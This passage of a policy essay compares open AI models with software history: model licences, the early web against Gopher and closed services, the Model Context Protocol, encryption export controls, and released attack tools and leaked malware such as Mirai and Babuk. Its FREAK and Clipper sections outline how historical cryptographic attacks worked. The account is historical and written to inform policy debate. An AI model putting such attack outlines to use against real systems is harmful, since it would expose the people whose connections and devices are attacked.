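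Permissive licences lose less if copyright does not apply, because they require little more than credit. The Linux Foundation has written one for AI models, OpenMDW, which already covers 19 models from Nvidia. In August 2026 the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the latest version. Restrictive terms such as Moonshot's, like copyleft, may be unenforceable if copyright does not apply, although a large hosting company may prefer to sign an agreement rather than test the law.

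Distillation creates another gap in share-alike terms. It copies a model's answers rather than its weights, so even a valid copyright in the weights might not help. According to RedMonk, developers usually object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service rather than of copyright, because it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* describes a method that may help identify a model's undeclared ancestors by measuring how well related models predict the fine-tuning data. But proof of ancestry is legally useful only if the original developer has a right to enforce.

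## The open web against closed online services

The World Wide Web depended as much on an open protocol as on licences, which govern what people may do with a copy of a program or a model. The protocol was a published set of rules for exchanging information that anyone could build into their own software. Mozilla cites the web as a precedent for open AI. Its chief technology officer writes that one company once tried to control how people reached the web, and that an open community prevented it.

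Tim Berners-Lee, a software engineer at the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, had a working version of the web by the end of 1990. A browser is a program that requests a page from another computer, the server, and displays it. The HTTP protocol defines how to make and answer the request, and pages in the HTML format can contain links to pages on any other server. One rival, the University of Minnesota's Gopher, also ran over the internet. Others, including AOL, CompuServe and the French Minitel, offered information and chat through their own networks.

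### CERN's release and the Gopher fee

Gopher presented information as menus of text files, and in the early 1990s far more people used it than the web. According to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016), Berners-Lee proposed combining the two systems in March 1992, but Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, turned him down. The team had about six programmers, who received no extra funding as Gopher spread and still had to answer the university's computer helpline. In early 1993 the university announced that businesses would have to pay to use its server software.

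Programmers who had contributed code to Gopher felt betrayed. In *FYI*, the mathematician John Franks (1993) called the fee a golden opportunity for the web. He understood it to be $5,000 a year plus 7.5 percent of gross receipts, which he thought scholarly journals could never afford. IBM refused to support protocols with restrictive licences internally, according to *The web's most important decision*, from The History of the Web. But the fee was narrower than many people thought. McCahill (1993) explained in *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD* that it applied only to commercial sites that ran the university's own server program, and that other people had written free ones.

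On April 30, 1993, two CERN directors signed a declaration that put a simple web browser, a server and a library of common code in the public domain. CERN gave up all intellectual property rights to the code and let anyone use, copy, change and distribute it (declaration quoted in Smith and Flückiger, *Licensing the Web*). People in many countries had already written more than 14 browsers. Berners-Lee (1993), in *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain*, argued that a shared library would keep different programs compatible and save their developers from repeating work. For the next version of its server, in November 1994, CERN kept the copyright and chose a permissive licence because it had begun to worry that others might appropriate the software.

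Berners-Lee, in a memoir passage quoted by VDict (2001), blames Gopher's decline more on the university's legal mistakes than on technical limits. The traffic figures support him only in part. Gopher traffic grew by 997 percent in 1993 despite the fee, while web traffic grew by 341,634 percent from almost nothing. The web overtook Gopher in spring 1994, and within months Gopher's traffic was falling. Lee cautions in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* that such figures exaggerate web use, since loading one page often transfers several files.

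CERN says its release had an immediate effect, and the number of known web servers did rise from about 70 in early May 1993 to more than 500 by the end of the year. But traffic on CERN's own server had already been doubling every four months for two years. Mosaic, the first popular graphical browser, also came out in 1993 and could show pictures within the text. Faster modems then made the wait for those pictures bearable. Lee adds that Gopher's developers kept too much of the work to themselves and took little part in the body that set internet standards. The fee probably hastened Gopher's decline, but pictures and faster modems might have caused the decline without it.

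### AOL, CompuServe and Minitel

AOL's customers paid to connect to the company's computers over a telephone line, and AOL decided what they found there. *AOL in December, 1994* (Slivka, 2017) reports that the service passed 1.25 million subscribers in November 1994, triple the number a year earlier. AOL already offered access to the web and Gopher as well as its own material. CNN Money (2003) reported that it had 26.5 million American customers at the end of 2002, after the first quarterly fall in its history.

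AOL grew about twentyfold between November 1994 and the end of 2002, while the web was spreading. Customers could use AOL to reach the web, so the company profited from the web even as its own content mattered less. AOL lost most of its customers later, when cable and telephone companies sold faster connections. It had 2.1 million dial-up customers in 2015 and a few thousand in 2021 (Associated Press, 2025). AOL ended its dial-up service on September 30, 2025.

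CompuServe lost customers much earlier. CNNfn's *CompuServe to struggle* (1996) reported 3.3 million subscribers in October 1996, when the company was retreating from the consumer market. It had about 2.6 million by September 1997, when AOL agreed to take over its online service, according to The Motley Fool's *Fool Conference Call Synopsis*. In February 1997, CompuServe's managers acknowledged that some members were leaving for companies that sold plain internet access.

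The French telephone authority launched Minitel in the early 1980s and gave free terminals to anyone with a telephone line. People used them to look up numbers, buy train tickets, check bank accounts and chat. Long Now Foundation's *Minitel Signs Off For Good* quotes a BBC estimate of 25 million users and 26,000 services in 1997, when nine million households had a terminal. Use had peaked in 1993 at more than 90 million hours, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*. Home computers could do more than the simple terminals, which were hard to improve. Forrester (2012), in *French Minitel switch-off imminent*, counted 810,000 remaining connections in the month Minitel closed.

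### Protocols, code and permission to publish

People often credit the web's success to "openness", which can mean three things: an open protocol, which lets anyone write compatible software; free code, which people can use instead of writing their own; and the freedom to put up a page or start a service without asking whoever runs the network.

| System in 1993 | Open protocol | Free code | Publishing without approval |
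|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gopher | Yes | Not for businesses using the university's server | Yes |
| Minitel | Partly | No | No |
| AOL and CompuServe | No | No | No |

Gopher is the best test of whether free code mattered, because it resembled the web in the other two respects. Its users' anger suggests that even a limited fee can drive developers away when a free alternative exists. In the mailing-list exchange *Internet analyses*, Gilmore and Levine (2026) compare Gopher with TCP/IP, the protocols that carry all internet traffic. The US Defense Department paid the University of California at Berkeley to write TCP/IP software. Gilmore doubts that researchers would have adopted TCP/IP so quickly if they had needed to license that software from a company.

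Not every program's code had to be free, though. Most people first saw the web through Netscape Navigator or Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which were both closed-source. A company could keep its browser's code secret, but it still had to follow the common protocol so that its customers could read other people's pages.

Minitel grew large even though the state had to approve each service provider. Providers could use any computer they liked, and the telephone authority published its technical guidelines, but at first only established publishers could use the system that billed customers. Entrepreneurs printed fake newspapers to qualify. Minitel took about 14 years to reach 26,000 services. By early 1995, less than two years after CERN's release, the search engine Lycos had indexed pages on 23,550 web servers. The comparison is rough, because the web was international and one server could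 hold many sites, but it suggests that publishing without approval helped the web grow fast.

### New concentrations of control

HTTP and HTML stayed open, but a few companies gained control of things these standards did not cover, such as search. HTTP can fetch a page from a known address but cannot find that address. In August 2024, the judge in the US government's case against Google found that the company had handled almost 90 percent of American searches in 2020, and almost 95 percent of those on mobile devices. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion to be the default search engine in other companies' browsers and phones.

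HTTP also provides no way for people to stay connected to their friends when they leave a social network. Facebook passed three billion monthly users in 2023, and someone who leaves it for a rival has to persuade their friends to move too.

App stores brought back the need for approval, which the web had done without. Apple reports that in 2024 it reviewed about 7.8 million app submissions and rejected 1.9 million. Its standard commission on digital sales is 30 percent, with a lower rate for small developers. IEEE Spectrum calls this model a privatised version of Minitel's billing system, whose operator kept about a third of the revenue.

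The browser market is concentrated in a different way, around one engine, the part of a browser that turns HTML into a visible page. Google leads development of the engine used in Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Opera and Samsung's browser, which together had roughly three-quarters of the page views StatCounter measured in 2025. Firefox, which uses Mozilla's own engine, had less than 3 percent. The code of Google's engine is open, but website owners test their pages mainly in Chrome, so Google's choices can become standards in practice.

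Open protocols prevented one company from owning the whole web but did little to stop a few companies from controlling how people use it. Although anyone can still publish a website, a shop that Google ranks on its tenth page of results gains little from that freedom, so one reading of this history is that openness failed.

On the other reading, openness kept it possible for people to leave a dominant product. Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent of browser use in the early 2000s, and Microsoft let five years pass between versions 6 and 7. People could switch to Firefox, and later to Chrome, and still visit the same sites. Google started as a website and needed nobody's approval. The history of browsers supports this reading well, but leaving was much harder for Facebook's users, whose friends and messages were inside one company's system. Openness has also helped new companies become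 dominant, especially Google.

### The Model Context Protocol

The web was open mainly because different products followed the same rules. Releasing a model's weights opens only one component and does not ensure that the model will work with its users' calendar, database or office software. A closed model can also follow an open protocol, as Netscape's closed browser did.

The closest AI equivalent to the web's protocols is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It connects AI applications to tools and data, such as the calendar an assistant needs to arrange a meeting.

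1. The application connects to a small program, called an MCP server, that the calendar company provides. The application asks what this server can do.
2. The server returns a list of functions, such as finding a free hour, with a description of each and the information it needs.
3. The application gives this list to the model together with the user's request.
4. The model replies with the name of a function and the details, such as a date. The application passes these to the server, sometimes after asking the user for permission.
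5. The server carries out the task and returns the result, which the application gives to the model.

Without a common protocol, 10 applications and 100 tools could require 1,000 connections. With MCP, each application and each tool needs one piece of connecting software, 110 in all. The application handles the communication, so its developer can replace the model without rebuilding the connections.

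Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation, on December 9, 2025. The project's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the download count is a poor measure of the number of users. Support in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, which compete with Anthropic's products, is better evidence of the protocol's success.

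According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), its founding contributions also included goose, an open-source AI agent from Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for instructions to coding agents. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the top-tier members. Similarly, Berners-Lee left CERN in 1994 to found the World Wide Web Consortium, which took over the web's standards.

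In early 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation announced 97 new members and a new chair, David Nalley. It later released the largest revision of MCP so far, described in Enterprise AI World's *The Agentic AI Foundation Updates Core Features of the Model Context Protocol*. Previously, companies with many users had to either send each user's requests to the same machine or keep a shared record of every session. The revision makes the protocol stateless, so any machine can answer a request without a record of earlier ones. The foundation also tightened security and set formal rules for governing the protocol.

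MCP has no standard way to move a user's ChatGPT memories and past conversations to a competitor, which could still tie that user to OpenAI. OpenAI also reviews apps before listing them in ChatGPT's directory, even though they connect through MCP, an open protocol. Developers therefore still need approval to reach many of ChatGPT's users, much as they do with Apple's App Store.

### Open connections or open weights

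The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that people debating AI focus too much on weights. In his view, a market stays open when customers can easily replace one component with another, whatever their licences. His main example is Apache, an open-source web server that competed with closed ones from Netscape and Microsoft in the 1990s. Apache's developers kept the core small and let anyone add extensions. OpenOffice also had open code, but its parts were so closely tied together that few outsiders contributed.

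O'Reilly overstates Apache's victory. He writes that Microsoft's server was history within a few years, but it still ran a large share of websites a decade later. His argument does fit how developers now work with AI. His colleague Addy Osmani knows almost nobody who changes a model's weights, but Osmani's colleagues constantly change the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and files. A developer whose harness works with several models can respond to a price rise by switching models, even if all of them are closed.

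However, an open protocol is of little use if every capable model is closed. A developer could still choose among suppliers, but all of them might raise prices or refuse the same customers. They might also change how their models behave in ways a harness cannot undo. O'Reilly reports a related concern from the developer Drew Breunig, who thinks laboratories are building more of a product's behaviour into the weights, where outsiders cannot edit it. Breunig uses the open models GLM and Kimi because they follow directions better in his own harness.

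For now, developers can switch to open models. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on September 1, 2026, and open models held the next four. O'Reilly's argument is strongest while developers have this option, because a protocol gives customers more bargaining power when they can switch to a model they run themselves.

The revival of browser competition depended on both open code and shared protocols. Mozilla developed Firefox from code that Netscape had released in 1998, and Google built the first version of Chrome on Apple's open-source engine. Neither had to start from scratch, and because the protocols were shared, their browsers could open existing web pages. Similarly, a company that leaves Claude for Kimi can keep its MCP connections, but it needs someone to keep funding open models good enough to replace Claude.

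## Export controls on encryption

Export controls on encryption are probably the strongest case in software history for the claim that restriction backfires. In the mid-1990s, Netscape offered a version of its browser with weaker encryption because American law treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Americans who bought the browser in a shop got encryption that nobody was likely to break, but people who downloaded it, in the United States or abroad, got a version that a student with one powerful computer could break in eight days. The government dropped most of this policy in 2000, but weakened encryption was still putting websites at risk in 2015.

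### Why the United States treated encryption as a munition

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only someone with the right key can read. The key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. An undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used an $83,000 graphics computer that tested 830,000 keys a second. It could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but would need about 10²⁵ years to try every 128-bit key.

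American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign messages. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), an opinion on the controls, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit quoted a State Department official who warned that terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign armed forces could use exported encryption to hide their communications. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress had requested, the controls were meant to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their access to foreign messages even with the controls.

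An exporter had to apply to the State Department, which had no deadline and could refuse on broad grounds of national interest. No court could review the decision. From 1992, mass-market programs could avoid most of this process if they used 40-bit keys and protected the exchange of those keys with numbers of no more than 512 bits. The National Research Council found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Banks could use stronger encryption for money transactions.

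### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting e-mail. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a second key secret to decrypt it. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for exporting a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

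The controls were especially hard to apply to printed code. In 1994 officials decided that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported freely, but the same programs on a disk needed a licence. PGP's supporters took advantage of this by printing its source code as books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Meanwhile, in April 1993, the government had offered companies a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would provide strong encryption that they could export but would also let the police decrypt calls. The chip sent a 128-bit field with each encrypted call. In this field, 32 bits identified the chip, and 80 contained the key for that call, encrypted with another key unique to the chip. Two agencies would each hold part of the unique key, and the police would need both parts. The last 16 bits were a checksum, a number calculated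 from other data so that the receiving chip could detect tampering. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a field with a valid checksum.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that this checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false fields until the chip accepted one. The two callers would then have strong encryption, and the police could learn nothing from the field. NIST, the US standards agency, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw did not expose anyone's messages. It also quoted Blaze's estimate that the search took 28 minutes, too long for someone waiting to make a phone call.

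The flaw embarrassed the government but was probably not why Clipper failed. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) argues that a sound design would have failed too. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper required a special chip when ordinary software could encrypt messages at almost no cost. AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the chip, a telephone device that sold for more than $1,000.

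### The Bernstein case and the new rules of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper about it or even instructions in English. It later withdrew its objection to the paper. Bernstein sued in February 1995 and won in the district court.

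In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein, by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and denied applicants an appeal to a court. The dissenting judge replied that most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in reading it.

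The case is a weaker precedent than the EFF, a digital rights group, suggests by summarising it as a ruling that source code is protected speech. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court withdrew its opinion in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before they did, and in 2003 Bernstein lost a challenge to the new rules because he lacked standing to sue. In April 2000, however, a different appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code.

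Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export mass-market products with strong encryption without a special licence, and programmers could publish open-source encryption code much more easily.

### FREAK and Logjam

When a browser and a website set up a secure connection, they first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s the standards for these connections included weak "export-grade" methods to comply with the American rules. Programmers kept these methods in their software after 2000 so it would still work with old products. This seemed safe because modern browsers did not request them.

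In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows.

1. The attacker asks a website's server for an export-grade key. This contains a 512-bit number, made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Finding those primes takes several hours and about $100 of computing.
2. When someone visits the site, the attacker intercepts the connection, perhaps on a shared wireless network, and changes the browser's request into one for export-grade encryption.
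3. The server replies with its weak key. Because of a bug, the browser accepts this key although it never asked for one, as the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains.
4. The attacker, who already knows the primes, can read and change everything that passes between them. Servers usually kept the same weak key until they restarted, so the attacker could use the result against many visitors.

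The researchers tried this on the website of the National Security Agency (NSA), which the controls were meant to help. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that they could insert their own content into the site but gained no access to the agency's internal network.

Logjam, published later that spring, exploited a fault in the standard itself and affected Diffie-Hellman, a different way of agreeing on keys. The export version of Diffie-Hellman relied on 512-bit prime numbers, and more than 92 percent of the vulnerable servers used one of the same two primes. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports that after a week of preparatory calculations for a single prime, the team could break any connection that used it in about a minute.

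The table gives the share of secure web servers that each attack affected. The figures for FREAK come from scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015).

| Servers | FREAK, March 3, 2015 | FREAK, later scan | Logjam |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | – |

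These figures measure exposure rather than theft. FREAK worked only on visitors whose browsers had the bug, but those browsers included Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome. Threatpost counted three attacks on export-grade encryption in 364 days, the last in March 2016.

Adrian (2016) argues in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its rules in time. Engineers drafted the flawed standard while Bernstein's lawsuit was under way. The rules explain why anyone wrote export-grade encryption, but software developers share the blame for keeping it. The more common of the two weak primes first appeared in the Apache web server in 2005, five years after the government loosened the rules.

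### What the controls cost and what they achieved

The best-documented harm is to lawful users. The National Research Council found that far more Americans used the weaker, downloadable version of the Netscape browser than the stronger one, because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with 40-bit encryption worldwide. American customers could replace it with something stronger, but the council expected many not to. Selling and supporting two versions was expensive, so companies tended to make one they could export. Some sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed all its encryption code to avoid breaking the rules, although the rules were supposed to exempt identity checks.

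Evidence that business moved abroad is weaker. Industry groups reported $160 million in known losses for 1993 and said that $6 billion to $9 billion in revenue was at risk. The council could not estimate the size of the affected market even to within a factor of 100, partly because customers who buy from a competitor seldom explain why. A survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but a government study found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption, which suggests that foreign companies had not yet taken over the main market.

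The controls also did little to stop determined adversaries. Major powers designed their own encryption, some of it unbreakable in practice, and hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download a program like PGP.

But the government had mainly wanted to delay the use of encryption, and it partly succeeded. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on use worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign companies had not filled the gap the controls left. Separate encryption programs were inconvenient and often badly designed. One foreign manual suggested that a customer called Bill might choose "billbum" as a key. Supporters of the controls pointed out that much of the foreign traffic agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. Some of this delay would have happened without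 the controls, since few Americans encrypted their messages even though the law let them use any method.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the delay was worthwhile, because the intelligence it preserved is secret. The council wanted the government to relax the controls progressively rather than end them immediately, according to Fight-Censorship Dispatch (1996).

Police had feared that strong encryption would make wiretaps useless. Blaze reports that they encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 American wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting evidence. They could often get the messages or keys from a suspect's computer instead. But the 2010 figures cover criminal investigations, not foreign intelligence, and predate the widespread use of encrypted messengers.

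### Whether the lesson applies to model weights

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, so a rule that weakens it exposes that person to attack. Keeping a model's weights private denies people a useful tool but does not make their existing software less secure. Signatories of the July 2026 letter would reply that defenders need capable models to find and repair faults, which is a reasonable objection to a long delay. But FREAK and Logjam did damage because weak encryption methods remained in shared software, and withholding a model leaves no such weakness there. A law requiring every model to contain secret access for the police would be a closer parallel, and it would raise many of the objections that Clipper did.

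Encryption was also easy to rebuild from a description. A competent programmer could type in Snuffle from four pages or a stronger method from a textbook. Readers of a research paper cannot rebuild a leading AI model from it, because they would also need data, scarce chips and a lot of money. Withholding weights can therefore keep a capability from small groups for longer than the encryption controls could. It does much less to stop China, whose companies train their own models, just as major powers designed their own encryption.

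Published weights are as easy to copy as PGP was. The National Research Council noted that a government could control encryption hardware much like other munitions, but that software could cross a border over a telephone line. By this reasoning, the chip export controls that Amodei supports are more likely to work than trying to recover weights after release.

The proposed rules for AI models resemble the old controls to different degrees:

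| Rule for models | Nearest equivalent for encryption | Main risk suggested by the history |
|---|---|---|
| A government licence for each release | Case-by-case export licences | Vague criteria and long delays make developers overcautious |
| A compulsory test with published criteria | Automatic approval of 40-bit products | The threshold goes out of date |
| A ban on releasing models above a fixed level of ability | The limit on key length | Lawful users get weaker products |
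| A ban on using foreign models | None, since encryption imports were unrestricted | The history offers little guidance |

Licensing is the closest match. It would also be the most exposed to the objections in the Bernstein case, unless the law set clear criteria and deadlines and allowed appeals to a court. But developers could not rely on that case to protect the publication of weights. The majority stressed that people write source code for other people to read, and it expressed no opinion on compiled programs. Weights are more like compiled programs because they are not written for people to read.

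A compulsory test could be much more predictable. To check that a 40-bit product used an approved method, the State Department sent the company sample data and a key. If the company encrypted the data correctly and sent it back, the product qualified automatically. Companies got a clear answer, but the limit was still 40 bits in 1996, when a student could break encryption that weak.

A threshold for AI models could also go out of date by continuing to block abilities that people could already get from foreign models. American law partly addressed this problem for goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had to consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product abroad, and they had to review the list of controlled goods periodically. Neither duty applied to munitions, the category that included most strong encryption until late 1996.

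## Public attack tools and leaked malware code

The closest software precedents for publishing something that people can use to attack others are programs that find or exploit security flaws, and malware whose source code became public. The history of encryption offers little evidence about this kind of release. Security researchers published some of the attack programs for defenders, while criminals posted or leaked others.

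Security specialists have argued for decades about whether to publish attack tools. Supporters say that companies often ignore a flaw until anyone can exploit it, and that defenders learn to stop attacks by practising them. Skilled attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant. Opponents reply that a public tool gives a working attack to people who lack the skill to build one. Those people can use it as long as some computers remain unpatched.

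### SATAN and Metasploit

In 1993 the American security specialist Dan Farmer and the Dutch programmer Wietse Venema wrote a paper that urged administrators to try breaking into their own systems. On April 5, 1995, they released a free program for this, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN). It probed computers over a network, listed their weaknesses and explained how to fix them, but it did not break in. The Independent reported that all the flaws it checked for were already public, although only dedicated administrators knew where to read about them.

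*Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995) reports that the head of the US Defense Department's computer security team compared releasing SATAN to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old". Farmer himself expected the program to cause some people serious damage. He had just become head of security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, which fired him, according to Erickson. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), Farmer says the company offered to let him stay if he withheld the program, gave it only to customers or helped turn it into a product, and that he refused. In their release notes, Venema and Farmer called SATAN a "two-edged sword" but pointed out that intruders already had more powerful tools.

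The predicted disaster did not happen. The CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports of break-ins, counted 2,412 incidents in 1995, only 3 percent more than in 1994, after a 75 percent rise in 1994. The centre warned that sites were handling more incidents themselves or reporting them to other teams, and that its staff had become better at recognising when several reports described the same incident. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) examined the centre's records of 4,299 incidents from 1989 to 1995 and found scanning programs, the category that includes SATAN, in 2.6 percent of them. The true share may be higher, because only 18 percent of the records mentioned any tool.

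Evidence that SATAN made the internet safer is also weak. Farmer told Grimes (2005), in *Dan Farmer*, that the publicity made people want security products. But late in 1996 he used SATAN and some extra tests to examine about 1,700 computers that ran the websites of banks, newspapers and other prominent organisations. He reported in *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1996) that 65 percent had significant security problems, compared with 33 percent of a random group. Hardly anyone noticed the survey, and he received only three e-mails about it, according to his *Testing methodology*. Nobody can tell whether security had improved without a similar survey from before SATAN's release, but many known flaws clearly remained despite the free tool and heavy publicity.

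The American researcher H. D. Moore went further in 2003 with Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of particular flaws. Critics feared that it would let unskilled people break into computers. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009, and Metasploit became a standard tool for penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report what they find. Instructors also use Metasploit to train penetration testers.

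Criminals use Metasploit too. In 2020, the security company Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 servers that controlled malicious software and attributed about a tenth of them to Metasploit, though legitimate testers may have run some of those. There is no comparable count of break-ins that Metasploit helped prevent.

### Mirai

Mirai was malware that infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, mostly by trying factory-default passwords. Its operators then directed the infected devices, together called a botnet, to flood a website with traffic until the site stopped working. Mirai appeared on August 1, 2016, and on September 30 one of its authors posted the source code on a hacker forum.

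In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked the botnet for seven months. They monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for the probes that infected devices sent to random addresses, looking for others to infect. Each Mirai probe repeated its target's address in a field that normally holds a random number, which would happen by chance only once in about 4.3 billion probes. This let the team separate Mirai from other traffic and count the devices searching at the start of each hour. They also collected 1,028 samples of the malware and traced the servers that controlled it.

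Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and between 200,000 and 300,000 by September. The number of infected devices peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

After the release, the team found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many people were running their own versions. Between late September and February, these versions launched 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. Some operators added passwords or made the malware harder to analyse. One variant caused the November peak by exploiting a flaw in home routers.

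Other operators succeeded without improving the code. Three weeks after the release, one group attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach. By the study's rough measure, this group had the largest botnet, but its malware samples showed no sign of further development. The attack is the best evidence in Mirai's history that publishing code gives a finished capability to people who might not have built it.

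However, the original authors had already caused serious harm before the release. Nine days earlier, they attacked the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, in the largest attack ever recorded there. Apart from the brief peak in November, the total number of infected devices stayed at or below its September level, probably because the new operators were competing for the same devices. They also attacked one another's servers. The release therefore seems to have increased the number of attackers more than the number of devices they controlled.

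Three Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating Mirai. They helped the FBI with other cases, and in 2018 a court sentenced each to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service. By then other people had long been using their code. In 2019 a London court sentenced Daniel Kaye to 32 months in prison for using a version of Mirai against the Liberian phone company Lonestar on behalf of someone at a competitor.

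### Hidden Tear and Babuk

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. In August 2015 the Turkish programmer Utku Sen published Hidden Tear, a simple example that he said was for teaching. He later explained that he had deliberately weakened its encryption so that experts could defeat any ransomware built from it.

Criminals soon adapted Hidden Tear. Sen had also published a second program, EDA2, with a backdoor in its control panel that he expected to use to recover victims' keys. This failed when a hosting company shut down the server of one group using EDA2, and the keys on it were lost. The criminals, who said they had a copy, offered to release the keys if Sen removed Hidden Tear from the internet. He agreed, but others had already copied the code, and new variants kept appearing for years. Researchers could often unlock victims' files because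 many criminals had kept Sen's weak encryption.

Babuk was professional ransomware rather than a teaching tool. The group behind it attacked the police department of Washington, D.C., in April 2021. That September, someone posted the complete source code, including a version for VMware ESXi, on a Russian-language forum. ESXi lets one server do the work of many separate computers, so encrypting one such server can stop much of a company's business.

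In 2023 the security company SentinelOne reported ten families of ransomware for ESXi that used code from the leak. The company suggested that some groups lacked the expertise to write such a program themselves. The reused code is stronger evidence that the leak spread a capability than a general rise in attacks would be. But several of these groups already had ransomware for Windows and might have bought or written an ESXi version without the leak.

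The Babuk leak also helped some victims. It contained decryption keys for earlier attacks, and within two months the security company Avast used them to make a free program that recovered those victims' files.

### What studies of publication have found

Researchers have mostly studied individual security flaws, because there are many of them and their dates are recorded. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that their discoverers announced publicly with flaws that they first reported privately, usually to the software's developer. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from attack-detection systems at 960 companies. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Temple University's notes on the study. Mitra and Ransbotham summarize their work on LSE's business blog.

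Public announcements made attacks start sooner and reach more of the companies, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham think attacks ended sooner because companies protected themselves faster and attackers then moved on to other flaws. Announcements had a larger effect when many flaws became public at once and security staff were busy. An earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found slightly fewer attacks in total after an immediate announcement.

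The same number of attacks can do different amounts of damage, because an attack is more likely to succeed before the flaw is fixed. The alerts recorded attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and only those the systems recognised. Announcing a flaw also helps attackers less than publishing a program that exploits it.

The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, has studied published exploit code with Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which security flaws to fix first. The institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) covers 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited. Attackers had the advantage in about nine of the 15 months studied, and in 12 if exploit code came out before the patch. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, publishing exploit code early gave attackers an average head start of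 47 days.

Whether attackers or defenders are ahead depends on how one measures it. In another summary of the same research, the Cyentia Institute says defenders were ahead most of the time. Defenders fixed half of the vulnerable systems within about a month of a patch's release, while attacks took two and a half months to reach half of their maximum spread.

The effect of timing is more consistent. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) was a larger study, covering nearly 500 organisations with 13 million computers and other devices. In its data, exploitation began an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. When the code came out afterwards, defenders appeared to benefit. This favours waiting to publish an exploit until developers have had time to prepare a patch, as many researchers already do.

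Supporters of publication can also point to *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, which found that disclosure made developers release patches faster. A private warning may therefore work best when the researcher also sets a date for publication. Google, for example, normally gives developers 90 days.

### Why the effect of a release is hard to measure

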